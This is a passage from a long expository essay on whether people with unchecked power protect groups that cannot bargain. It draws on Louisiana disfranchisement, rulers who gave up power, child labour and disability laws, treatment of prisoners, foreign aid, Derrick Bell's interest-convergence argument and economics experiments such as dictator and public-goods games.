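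| Year | Black voters registered in Louisiana | Share of all registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 127,923 | 50% |
| 1897 | 130,344 | 44% |
| January 1898 | 12,902 | 15% |
| 1900 | 5,320 | 4% |
| 1910 | 730 | 0.6% |

The US Supreme Court later wrote that 44 per cent of the state's registered voters were black when the state adopted a new constitution in 1898. The real share was much lower by then, because the legislature had made everybody register again under stricter rules. White registration also fell by more than half, from 164,088 to 74,133.

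The new constitution required voters to pass an education test or own property, but it let white voters back in by exempting any man who had been able to vote on 1 January 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. Almost no black man in Louisiana could vote on that date. One delegate said the convention's task was "to disfranchise as many Negroes and as few whites as possible".

White politicians took about twenty years after the soldiers left to do this, which doesn't fit well with a simple version of the power explanation. But black voters had lost much of their influence long before they lost their registration. White mobs used violence in the elections of 1878 and 1884, and officials could miscount the votes of people who weren't intimidated. Washington might also have intervened again. The House of Representatives passed a bill to supervise federal elections in 1890, and southern senators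 didn't manage to block it until the next year. Then in 1896 poor white farmers and black Republicans backed the same candidate for governor, who lost an election full of fraud. Black votes had thus become a greater threat to the ruling Democrats at a time when federal intervention was becoming less likely.

Losing the vote also made black schools worse. Suresh Naidu (2012) found that when southern states brought in poll taxes and literacy tests, the number of teachers per child fell by 10 to 23 per cent in black schools and hardly at all in white schools.

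After the Supreme Court struck down exemptions like Louisiana's, the state adopted a test in 1921 that required voters to interpret any passage of the constitution to an official's satisfaction. Black registration began to recover in the 1940s, but Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, found that it fell by nearly 30 percentage points in parishes (counties) that used the test. White registration hardly changed. Judge John Minor Wisdom (1963), in *United States v. State of Louisiana*, called the test "a sophisticated scheme to disfranchise Negroes".

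Federal power returned with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which suspended literacy tests and allowed federal officials to register voters. In Louisiana, the share of black adults who were registered rose from 32 to 59 per cent within about two years. White opinion was becoming less hostile, but it cannot have changed nearly that fast.

### Rulers who gave up power

George Washington commanded the army that won American independence, and in December 1783 he resigned and went home. In 1796 he declined to run for a third term as president, though he would probably have won. He cared a great deal about being known as a man who did not want power, and his reluctance seems to have been sincere.

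He also faced strong checks. By the time he resigned, he had already sent most of his unpaid army home. A dictator would have had to control thirteen states full of armed men who had just fought a king. Washington had much more power over the slaves on his estate, and there he behaved differently. As president, he lived in Pennsylvania, where a law let slaves claim their freedom if their owner kept them there for six months. He sent his slaves out of the state for short periods to prevent this. When a young woman called Ona Judge escaped in 1796, he spent years trying to recover her.

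Washington's will freed the 123 slaves he owned, but it took effect only when he could no longer use their labour. No law required him to free them, and doing so cost his heirs a fortune. He therefore cannot have been indifferent to the people he enslaved, but his concern took a long time to outweigh his own interests.

Ashoka ruled most of India in the third century BC. After conquering Kalinga, on the east coast, he expressed regret in an inscription that 100,000 people had been killed and 150,000 deported. He urged his descendants to prefer conquest by moral example to conquest by force. As far as we know, no rival was strong enough to make him write this, so it may be the best ancient example of an unchecked ruler restraining himself.

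But nearly all the evidence for his change of heart comes from Ashoka himself or from Buddhist legends, written centuries later by people who had a reason to make him wicked before his conversion and saintly after it. He kept Kalinga, and there is no sign that he let the deported people go home. He also kept the death penalty, and in the same inscription where he expresses remorse, he warns the forest peoples that he still has the power to punish them. The versions he put up in Kalinga leave out the passage about his remorse. He may have sincerely regretted the war and also found remorse useful for governing an empire that had little left to conquer.

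Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more than either of them. In 1989 the Soviet Union had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany, and earlier Soviet leaders had crushed revolts in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Gorbachev left his troops in their barracks while one communist government after another fell. China's leaders had sent tanks against protesters in Beijing that June, so he knew that force was an option.

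Gorbachev had practical reasons to avoid repression. The Soviet economy was in trouble, the army had just left Afghanistan after a long, failed war, and he wanted Western loans and an end to the arms race. He also expected reformed communists to stay in charge in eastern Europe, so what looks like generosity was partly a mistake, like many of the transitions to democracy that Treisman studied. He was not always peaceful at home either. In January 1990 he declared a state of emergency in Baku, Azerbaijan, and Soviet troops killed more than a hundred people there.

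Still, a different Soviet leader could have faced the same debts and ordered the army to shoot, at least for a while. Many historians of Gorbachev think he strongly disliked bloodshed. The checks discouraged the use of force, and his values probably influenced whether he would use it anyway.

### Who gets unchecked power, and who is remembered

People who reach unchecked power are not a fair sample of humanity. Suppose one person in twenty would abuse unlimited power, and such people are ten times as likely as others to seek and win it. About a third of unchecked rulers would then abuse their power. Leopold inherited the Belgian throne, but he spent years looking for a colony before he got the Congo, and a gentler man might not have wanted one. His record there is therefore weak evidence about what most people would do with the same power.

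Unchecked rulers do not all behave alike, either. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, so the timing of each succession was a matter of chance. Economic growth often changed sharply after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but not after a democratic leader did. Growth is a poor measure of kindness, but the finding suggests that a ruler's personal qualities matter more when nobody can restrain him. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, have used their freedom for the public good, but he thinks they are rare.

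Our memory of these cases is also selective. Roes argues that the Congo atrocities are remembered partly because of the campaign against them, which drew attention away from similar violence in other colonies. Washington is famous for resigning because victorious generals often don't. Hardly anyone remembers the people who turned down power before they had it, or the many local lords who could have been cruel but weren't. We can therefore learn very little about how common tyrants or saints are by counting the famous ones.

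### Do values outlast the checks?

If checks train people to behave decently, the habit might survive after the checks disappear. Sascha Becker and three other economists looked for such a lasting effect in *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!* (2016). The Habsburg Empire, which had a fairly honest bureaucracy, collapsed in 1918, and its old border now runs through several countries. Nearly ninety years later, people on the former Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more and paid fewer bribes than people just across the border. This is encouraging, although trusting officials is not the same as caring about strangers.

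Evidence from the Kuba of the Congo points the other way. Before the colonial period, the Kuba had a powerful kingdom with courts, police and taxes, while their neighbours lived in small chiefdoms. James Robinson and three colleagues (2017) had descendants of both groups play games in which they could secretly keep money that the rules assigned to someone else. Descendants of the kingdom's subjects cheated more. The researchers suggest that parents may put less effort into teaching honesty where a state already punishes dishonesty. If so, an effective check on dishonesty can slowly weaken the values people would need if the check were gone.

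Cruel rule can also have lasting effects. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* compared villages on either side of the arbitrary borders of Leopold's rubber concessions. People inside the old concessions are poorer, less healthy and less educated today, and their chiefs provide fewer public goods and are less often elected. But the villagers are more trusting and more willing to share. The chiefs had answered to the companies, and ordinary people may have survived by helping one another.

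Good and bad values can both last for generations, and a check on power isn't guaranteed to leave good ones behind. Many established democracies may now be a test of whether it does. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden asks thousands of experts to score how democratic each country is. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 becoming more democratic. The level of democracy for the average person had fallen to where it was in 1978. The average country had fallen only to its 1995 level, because several of the most populous countries had declined the most.

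In the United States, V-Dem's measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest level in more than a century, while V-Dem's measures of elections held steady. The politicians responsible had lived in a democracy all their lives, but any respect they had absorbed for its limits did not stop them. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) found in survey experiments that only a small fraction of American voters would abandon their favoured candidate for behaving undemocratically. Democratic values may therefore restrain politicians least when voters most dislike the other side.

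Expert scores can also reflect experts' moods. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) examined more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. But their data end before the changes in the United States in 2025, and a government can weaken courts and legislatures for some time before it wins elections unfairly.

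In the spring of 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down part of the Voting Rights Act. Louisiana's governor then postponed the state's US House primaries, after people had already cast votes, to give legislators time to eliminate a majority-black district (News From The States, 2026). Most black voters in Louisiana support the Democrats, so the Republicans who run the state had a partisan motive, as New York's politicians did in 1821. Black Louisianans can still register and vote, which almost none could do in 1910.

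## Protection for groups that could not bargain

Britain adopted a Factory Act to protect children in textile mills on 29 August 1833, the day after the act abolishing colonial slavery became law. Small children have no vote and no union, whereas Black Louisianans can fight back with votes, lawyers and allies in Congress. If rights depended entirely on leverage, the law would do very little for small children.

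### Children at work

Britain's Factory Act of 1833 stopped most textile mills from employing children under nine, and limited those aged nine to twelve to 48 hours a week. It also created four inspectors, because mill owners had largely ignored earlier laws that nobody enforced.

Richard Oastler, a land agent who compared Yorkshire's mill children to slaves, led the campaign for a ten-hour limit on children's work with evangelical politicians such as Lord Ashley. These leaders had little to gain from it, but the adult mill workers who joined them did have an interest. Adults needed child assistants, so they expected the limit to shorten their own day too. The government instead let owners employ children in shifts, and the adults went on working as long as before. So Parliament helped the children without giving the adults, who could strike, the shorter day they wanted.

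The sacrifice was smaller than it looks. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the law suited the owners of large steam-powered mills because it did more harm to their water-powered rivals, which needed long hours to catch up after a dry spell. Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that mills were already using fewer young children as machines improved.

Boys who climbed chimneys to clean them waited much longer for help. Parliament set a minimum age of eight in 1788 and banned the practice in 1840, but householders and master sweeps mostly ignored both laws, although brushes could clean most chimneys. The ban began to work only after 1875, when sweeps had to get a licence from the police every year. Pity had led Parliament to pass several laws by then, but nobody had had the power to enforce them.

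In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down federal limits on child labour in 1918 and 1922. Congress passed a lasting law in 1938, when millions of unemployed adults had reason to want children out of the factories. Governments also had their own reasons to want healthy children. Britain began to provide school meals in 1906, after the army had rejected large numbers of sickly recruits for the Boer War.

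### Cruelty to children and animals

Laws against beating and starving children met less resistance, because hardly anyone made money from such treatment. In 1874 Etta Wheeler, a church worker in New York, found that a foster mother was beating a girl called Mary Ellen Wilson. Wheeler turned to Henry Bergh, who had founded a society to protect animals. Bergh helped rescue the girl and then helped found a similar society for children, which soon won new laws and the power to help enforce them. Some of its supporters also feared that neglected children would become criminals, but that fear does not explain why Wheeler kept looking for help for one child.

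As Hume pointed out, animals cannot make anyone fear their resentment. In 1822 Britain outlawed cruelty to horses and cattle, 67 years before its first act specifically against cruelty to children, and in 1835 it banned bull-baiting. Middle-class and religious campaigners pressed for these laws, which cost farmers very little. But profitable farming kept growing, and people now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. The European Union did impose a real cost on farmers when it banned the barest cages for hens from 2012, though it still allows larger cages.

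### People with severe disabilities

Children grow up to be workers, soldiers and voters. Many people with severe intellectual disabilities will never be any of these, and governments have treated them appallingly. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many because officials considered them "feeble-minded". Nazi Germany gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and care homes in 1940 and 1941.

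In August 1941, Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, gave a sermon denouncing the killing of patients as murder. He also warned his listeners that the same reasoning would justify killing wounded soldiers and anyone who grew old and frail. Hitler stopped the gassing three weeks later. He needed Catholic support for the war, though the killers had also roughly reached their original target. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients less visibly, with drugs and starvation, and the total in Germany and the territories it occupied eventually passed 200,000. The patients' relatives and fellow Catholics had only enough leverage to make the government more discreet about the killing.

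In the United States, the main change came in 1975, when Congress required public schools to educate every child with a disability. Congress had found that schools were shutting out about a million of these children. The law was expensive because educating a child with a disability costs, on average, about twice as much as educating other children. Congress promised to cover up to 40 per cent of the average cost per pupil, but it has usually paid less than half of that and left states and school districts to pay the rest.

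Parents had pressed for the Education for All Handicapped Children Act of 1975 through lawsuits and lobbying. They used their votes out of love for their children, who could not vote. Most members of Congress had no disabled child, but the House passed the final bill by 404 votes to 7. Self-interest may have helped, because anyone can have a disabled child or suffer a serious accident. White voters never had to worry that they would become black, which may be one reason why disabled children's right to schooling met much less opposition than desegregation.

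### Enemy prisoners

A captured soldier cannot protect himself, but his army can retaliate if it holds prisoners too. In October 1942, Germany shackled more than a thousand Allied prisoners after finding that British and Canadian raiders had tied up captured Germans. Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in response, and both sides eventually stopped.

The political scientist James Morrow has studied how often such threats of retaliation hold armies back. *Gaming the Laws of War*, a New Rambler review of his later book, describes his data on wars between states from 1899 to 1991. For each pair of enemies, he scored how well each side followed the rules on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians and poison gas.

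Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, concludes that the treaties work mainly through reciprocity, and that reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified the treaty. In the draft of his book, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), he estimates that once one side had broken a rule, the chance of the other side breaking it too was over 40 per cent on the following day, almost five in six within five days and 95 per cent within a month.

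Morrow also looked for armies that behaved well while their enemies frequently committed serious violations. Most of the ones he found had little means of retaliating. North Korea, for example, could not respond in kind when its cities were bombed. One side seemed to have chosen to remain humane in only seven cases, all concerning the enemy's wounded. He concludes that unilateral moral restraint is very rare.

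These figures do not prove that fear of retaliation caused the good behaviour. Two armies may both avoid poison gas because neither has any, and both may start killing prisoners in the same week because the fighting has become more savage. Morrow uses statistical methods to allow for some of these other explanations, but he accepts that his data cannot show whether the second side meant its violations as retaliation. He also had to give default scores to cases for which he found no evidence.

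Democracies that had ratified a treaty tended to obey it even if their enemy had not. Democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty broke the rules more often than other states did, largely because they bombed cities, so conscience may not explain why the others obeyed. Morrow thinks democratic leaders may fear their own voters if they break a public promise, or may be used to obeying the law. Neither motive requires much concern for the enemy, though voters who punish leaders for cruelty to foreign prisoners presumably feel some.

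Racial hatred could outweigh self-interest. About 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers captured by Germany died, compared with around 4 per cent of its British and American prisoners. Germany had more reason to fear retaliation from Britain and the United States, which held many German prisoners, but the Nazis also regarded Slavs as inferior. At Fukuoka in Japan, officers beheaded 17 American airmen on 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce the surrender. The officers seem to have wanted revenge, since the killings could no longer prevent air raids and exposed them to trial by the victors.

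The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid governments to mistreat prisoners in retaliation for the enemy's mistreatment of prisoners. But the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) argues that soldiers and governments still judge what is fair in war by what they expect from the other side. This is worrying for prisoners whose own side holds no captives and so cannot offer good treatment in return.

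### The foreign poor

People in poor countries usually have even less leverage over rich countries, yet rich countries have given them aid since the late 1940s. In *Moral Vision in International Politics*, David Lumsdaine examined the aid policies of eighteen rich democracies from 1949 to 1989 and concluded that moral conviction did much to shape them.

Lumsdaine found that aid donors increasingly followed rules that favoured the neediest countries and reduced the donors' own leverage. If they had mainly wanted influence, they would probably have kept control of the money and favoured useful allies. He also found that countries that did more about poverty at home gave more abroad, as we would expect if the same sympathy motivated both.

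Strategic interests also influenced aid, especially from the United States. *Aiding and Abetting*, a book on American aid, describes how Congress tied aid more closely to security in 1951, after the communist victory in China and the invasion of South Korea. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The increase came when the country's vote was more valuable, even though its people were no poorer.

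The end of the Cold War removed one of the main strategic reasons for aid. Rich countries gave about 0.33 per cent of their national income in aid in 1992 and 0.22 per cent in 1997. The drop suggests that rivalry with the Soviet Union had motivated a good part of the aid, but most of it continued, and aid grew again in the 2000s. In 2003 the United States began paying for HIV treatment in Africa and elsewhere, a programme that has saved more than 20 million lives. Evangelical Christians and AIDS activists had pressed for it, and no African government could have forced the United States to fund it.

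President Trump froze most American aid on his first day back in office in January 2025, and by March the government had cancelled 83 per cent of the programmes run by USAID, its main aid agency. Patients lost treatment before anyone had arranged a replacement. A study in *The Lancet* projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts continued. That figure depends on how much of the lost aid other donors and the patients' own governments replace, but even a small fraction of it would be a very large number of deaths.

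Britain announced in February 2025 that it would reduce aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. Germany and France were also cutting their aid budgets in 2025 and 2026. Russia's war had made Europeans feel less safe, so these cuts fit Buchanan and Powell's view that concern for outsiders is a luxury. The American cuts fit it less well, because the United States was richer than ever and faced no comparable new threat.

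Some people in power still cared. In early 2026 Congress approved about $50 billion for foreign affairs, roughly a sixth less than the year before but far more than Trump had requested. Even so, aid has proved a very insecure form of protection. A government that abruptly stopped its own citizens' pensions would expect to lose the next election, but Malawians who lose their medicine when the United States cuts aid cannot vote in American elections.

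### What helped the voiceless?

If sympathy is so unreliable without leverage, people not yet born are in a particularly weak position. *What Helped the Voiceless?* (Mauricio, 2020), a report on a forum for people interested in effective charity, looks to history for ways to protect them. It focuses on the abolition of slavery and the extension of the vote to poorer people in many countries. It also examines climate policy and the rules for genetic engineering and, briefly, the treatment of children and animals.

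His model resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's but is looser. A powerful group decides whether to give a weaker one legal protection or political representation, mainly by considering what it would gain or lose. Seven forces affect the decision.

| Force | Effect | Example | If the weaker group has no voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from exploiting the group | Exclusion | Atlantic slave trade | Still applies |
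| Cost of including it, such as higher taxes | Exclusion | Slow spread of the vote in very unequal countries | Still applies |
| Hostile values | Exclusion | Dehumanisation in wartime | Still applies |
| The group's ability to resist | Inclusion | Revolution in Haiti | Disappears |
| Its value as an ally | Inclusion | American states that wanted settlers | Disappears |
| Pressure from other countries | Inclusion | Britain's campaign against the slave trade | Weaker |
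| Sympathetic values | Inclusion | Abolitionist societies | Still applies |

Mauricio concludes that sympathetic values made a difference, but several other motives were each at least as influential. He thinks Singer's account of an expanding moral circle leaves out most of what drove inclusion, because the powerful often had to be coerced, replaced or offered something in return. He therefore sees little reason to expect the trend toward inclusion to reach people who cannot exert influence.

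He does not think self-interest explains everything. He thinks early campaigners against cruelty to children were highly humanitarian, and notes that they succeeded quickly where reform required little sacrifice. But he argues that some apparent victories for the voiceless were mostly luck. In 1975, for example, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. Those precautions may protect future generations, but the scientists were mainly worried about people already alive.

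Mauricio also suggests that values often changed after the law did. A group that has gained power can argue for its own equality, and children grow up thinking the new rules are normal. Businesses that had a financial reason to defend the old rules disappear. Organisations that have publicly praised a reform find it embarrassing to turn against it.

He calls this part of his theory speculative, but there is some evidence for it. Eugene Ofosu and three other psychologists reported in 2019 that prejudice against gay people was already falling in American states before they legalised same-sex marriage, and fell about twice as fast afterwards. Legalisation may therefore have sped up a change in attitudes that had already begun. The British petitions against the slave trade are a clearer counterexample, because they began long before Parliament banned the trade.

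Mauricio says he is not a professional historian and asks readers to scrutinise his conclusions. He built the model from the same cases he uses to support it, so the good fit is weak evidence. The forces also overlap. For instance, if slaves can wreck expensive machinery, they are both better able to resist and less profitable to exploit, and counting this twice would be a mistake.

His choice of cases also matters. Workers who wanted the vote campaigned for themselves, and unsurprisingly their own pressure helped them get it. Their success is therefore weaker evidence of what allies can achieve for people who cannot campaign at all. Children and disabled people are better evidence, and they did gain costly protections, though usually with help from parents or from people with interests of their own.

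### When white interests and black interests met

The legal scholar Derrick Bell thought that this kind of overlap explained *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that states could not segregate public schools by race. Black families had been challenging segregated schools for a century, and Bell (1980) asked in *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* why the Court changed its mind when it did.

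His answer was that black people's interest in equality "will be accommodated only when it converges with the interests of whites". He identified three such interests from the early 1950s. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union for support in Asia and Africa. It needed to reassure black Americans who had fought for freedom abroad and come home to discrimination and violence. And some white people believed that segregation was holding back industry in the South.

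Bell accepted that some whites opposed segregation simply because it was wrong. He thought they were too few to bring about reform, and he believed the same had been true of abolition. He also expected the courts to stop helping once a remedy threatened the position of middle- and upper-class whites.

Dudziak's *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988) supported the first part of the argument with government records. Newspapers around the world were reporting on American racism, including insults to visiting nonwhite diplomats, and the State Department considered this a serious problem. In December 1952, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills" (Inkstick, *Foreign Policy Lessons from Brown v. Board of Education*). Its brief also quoted a letter from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who wrote that the damage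 to foreign relations was growing (Legal History Blog, 2009).

This is good evidence of what the government wanted, but weaker evidence of why the justices voted as they did. Government lawyers choose arguments they think will persuade, and some of them may have used the Cold War to advance a cause they already believed in. Dudziak presents foreign policy as one critical factor among others, including moral considerations and pressure from black Americans.

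Briker and Driver show in *Brown and Red* that many segregationists sincerely believed that fighting communism meant defending segregation. They thought integration would expand central government and create the discord the Soviets wanted. Because opponents of communism drew opposite conclusions about race, the Cold War alone cannot explain which conclusion won.

The word "interest" is also unclear. Aziz Huq asks what Bell counted as an interest, and Bell plainly included the wish to look credible abroad. Johnson, in *Trying to Save the White Man's Soul*, argues that white Americans also have permanent spiritual and democratic interests in racial justice. That may be a useful way to persuade people. But if a clear conscience counts as an interest, Bell's theory can explain any reform and is no longer an alternative to the benevolence explanation.

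White opinion was changing before and after the ruling. In 1942 about a third of white Americans told pollsters that black and white children should go to the same schools. About half said so in 1956, and nearly everyone did by the 1990s. The early increase suggests that sympathy was not only a result of the law, though the later increase fits Mauricio's suggestion that people come to accept what the law has made normal.

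School desegregation supports Derrick Bell's argument more strongly. Brown v. Board of Education improved America's image at once, but ten years later only about 1 per cent of black children in the South went to school with whites. That changed after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools. Before it passed, black protesters had filled the jails and disrupted business in southern cities. By the early 1970s, about nine in ten black children in the South attended school with at least some white children.

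Courts mostly left northern suburbs out of school desegregation. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Supreme Court blocked a plan to desegregate Detroit's schools together with those of its mainly white suburbs. The Court emphasised local control, which Derrick Bell took as a sign that black and white interests had begun to diverge.

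## Experiments on people freed from checks

A court ruling like *Milliken* removes one check while politics, wages and opinion are also changing, but in a laboratory researchers can change the check alone.

### Adding and removing punishment

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into anonymous groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round, which they could later exchange for money. A student could keep the tokens or put some into a group project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. If all four put in everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens. But a student got back only 0.4 of each token he put in, so a selfish student would put in nothing and collect his share of what the others put in.

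The students played ten rounds like this. In another ten rounds, they could also see what each member had contributed and pay to punish any of them. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth and cost the punisher at least one token.

In groups that stayed together, the average contribution in the last round was 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, the averages were 1.9 and 12.3. Contributions dropped as soon as the students lost the power to punish, and jumped as soon as they gained it.

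The threat of punishment worked because many students were angry enough at freeloaders to spend their own money punishing them. A purely selfish student would never have paid to punish a stranger he was unlikely to meet again, so the check on selfish people depended on others who were not acting selfishly. The result therefore supports the power explanation less clearly than it seems to, though anger at a cheat is hardly the same as benevolence.

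Contributions could have declined without punishment even if most students were not selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute slightly less than the others. Suppose nobody intends to exploit anyone, but everybody starts at 10 tokens and then gives 80 per cent of the previous round's average. By the tenth round, they will be giving about 1.3 tokens each.

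Punishment does not work everywhere. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In some cities, students punished people who matched or exceeded their own contribution about as harshly as they punished freeloaders.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
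| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

*Tokens out of 20, averaged over ten rounds.*

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no statistically significant difference to contributions. Revenge was probably one reason, since students who had just lost tokens to punishment tended to spend more on punishing cooperators in the next round. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of cooperators in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of offences like tax evasion and fare dodging. With so few countries, it is hard to say what causes what, but the pattern fits Eisner's view that people give up private revenge when they trust the courts.

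### When only one person has a say

In these games everybody could hurt everybody else. The dictator game is closer to unchecked power, because one person, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has to accept the decision.

In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. People offer about 40 per cent of the money on average. In the dictator game, the stranger can't refuse. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that dictators gave away 28 per cent on average. About 36 per cent gave nothing and 17 per cent split the money equally. If we simply compare the two averages, roughly 70 per cent of the generosity remains when the other person can't refuse.

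Michel Handgraaf and four colleagues reported in 2008 that people offered less as the recipient's power to hurt them by refusing the offer shrank, but offered more again once the recipient had no power at all. People seem to have felt responsible for recipients who were completely helpless. Having a little leverage may therefore be worse than having none, because others see the person as a weak opponent and not as someone in their care.

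But much of what dictators give may have little to do with concern for the stranger. When Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues ran a game in the 1990s in which not even the experimenters could tell who had given what, giving fell by about half. Jason Dana and two colleagues (2006) let dictators leave a $10 game with $9, without the other person ever learning that there had been a game. About a third left. Someone who cared only about money would have stayed and kept all $10, and someone who wanted the stranger to have a dollar would have stayed and given it. Those who left apparently wanted to avoid disappointing someone who knew what they could have given. When the other person would never find out about the game even if the dictator stayed, almost nobody paid to leave.

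John List (2007) modified the game by letting dictators take money as well as give it. Both players started with $5, and the dictator had another $5 to divide. In the ordinary version, 71 per cent of dictators gave something. When they could also take up to $5 from the other player, only 10 per cent gave anything, and the average dictator took about $2.50. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) also found that an option to take made people give less. Engel had reported no significant effect of such options, but Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann reanalysed his data in 2014 and found a substantial one.

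Some of the generosity was probably sincere. When both of List's players had worked for their money, about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took, so many people respected what a stranger had earned when they could have taken it. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman (1996) found that dictators whose choices were completely anonymous gave about 10 per cent to another student but about 30 per cent to the Red Cross. The student was probably no worse off than the dictator, so keeping the money was not especially unkind. People with real power over the poor or the sick face a decision more like the one about the Red Cross.

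### Does power corrupt?

The most famous experiment on power is poor evidence of how power affects people. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners in a basement at Stanford University, and he ended the experiment after six days because the guards were abusing the prisoners. Thibault Le Texier, who went through the archives, reported in 2019 that the experimenters had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners.

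Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people real power over other people's pay and let them decide what to do with it. In the first of two experiments, with 478 students, they picked 162 leaders at random and gave each of them one or three followers. A leader could leave the standard payments alone, give up a little so that followers got more, or take 50 extra points at a total cost of 60 points to the followers. Some leaders had a fourth option, which was to take 150 points at a cost of 180. This is how likely leaders were to enrich themselves at their followers' expense:

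| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In the second experiment, the students first said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 per cent named the option that enriched the leader at the followers' expense. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each, and some of them gained more power after the fifth and tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 81 per cent of those who gained power chose it at least once in the last ten decisions, compared with 53 per cent of those whose power stayed the same. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but gaining power affected them about as much as it affected the others. Gaining power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone.

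These results may show the effect of temptation more than of power. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain by being selfish. When a leader had three followers, their loss of 60 points also came to only 20 each, and it may be easier to take a little from three people than a lot from one. In the second experiment, the estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose only from 20 to 25 per cent when he gained two followers, but then to 39 per cent when he gained the more lucrative option.

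Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same design with 177 leaders in *Does power corrupt the mind?*. Having more options again made leaders more selfish. Having more followers made their reasoning about moral dilemmas less principled, but the evidence that this led them to keep more money was only suggestive. So it is fairly well established that people take more when more is available, but less clear that command over others changes their character.

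Most research on the psychology of power uses weaker methods. Many experimenters ask people to remember a time when they had power or to play the part of a manager, and Giurge and colleagues warn that these tasks can hint to participants how they are supposed to behave. Some well-known results have also failed to replicate. *Many Labs 3* (2016), in which researchers at some 20 universities repeated ten psychology experiments, did not reproduce the finding that feeling powerful makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view.

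The largest review so far, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), combined 432 papers with nearly 270,000 participants. It found that power goes with more attention to rewards, more positive feelings and less inhibited behaviour. According to *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), the research links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression and sexual harassment. Tyler Sabey, who led the review, compares power to caffeine because he thinks it strengthens whatever a person was already inclined to do.

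Smaller studies support this. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found that feeling powerful was associated with more selfishness in people who did not consider being moral an important part of who they were, and with less in people who did. Lamprinakos and four colleagues reported in 2024 that power could make people cheat more or less, depending on what they had already been thinking. If power mainly amplifies existing traits, its effects depend heavily on who gets it, which is discouraging if ruthless people are the most likely to seek it.

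Whether anyone is watching may affect how powerful people behave as much as their character does. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that making people feel powerful had no significant average effect on how much they helped others. But when other people could see what they did, those who felt powerful were 0.75 standard deviations more helpful than those who felt powerless, a large difference. When nobody could see, they were 0.37 standard deviations less helpful, although this second result was borderline and could be due to chance.

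If that pattern is real, even the mild check of being seen can reverse the effect of power. But the evidence is thin. The ten results for visible behaviour come from only four works, and two report identical sample sizes, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted some experiments twice.

### Do markets make people fairer?

In the dictator game nobody can punish the dictator, so generosity may reflect values people bring with them. Joseph Henrich and his colleagues used this and other games to compare 15 societies, including hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and wage workers in Missouri. They measured reliance on markets by the share of food people bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering it. Their results, published in 2010, showed that people offered more to strangers in societies that relied more on markets. People also offered more if they belonged to a world religion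 such as Christianity or Islam. Moving from no market food and a local religion to only market food and a world religion was associated with an increase of about 23 percentage points in dictators' offers.

Henrich thinks that markets spread because societies developed norms of fair dealing with strangers, and that people who grow up with such norms come to follow them for their own sake. If so, commerce could give traders a reason to keep the peace and also turn that check into a habit, as with Elias's courtiers.

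But causation could also run the other way, because people who already deal fairly with strangers will find it easier to trade. In 2008, Michael Gurven and two colleagues found that generosity differed a good deal between Tsimane villages in Bolivia, but that experience of markets did not explain the differences. People used to markets may also just recognise a game about cash and strangers as an occasion to split things evenly.

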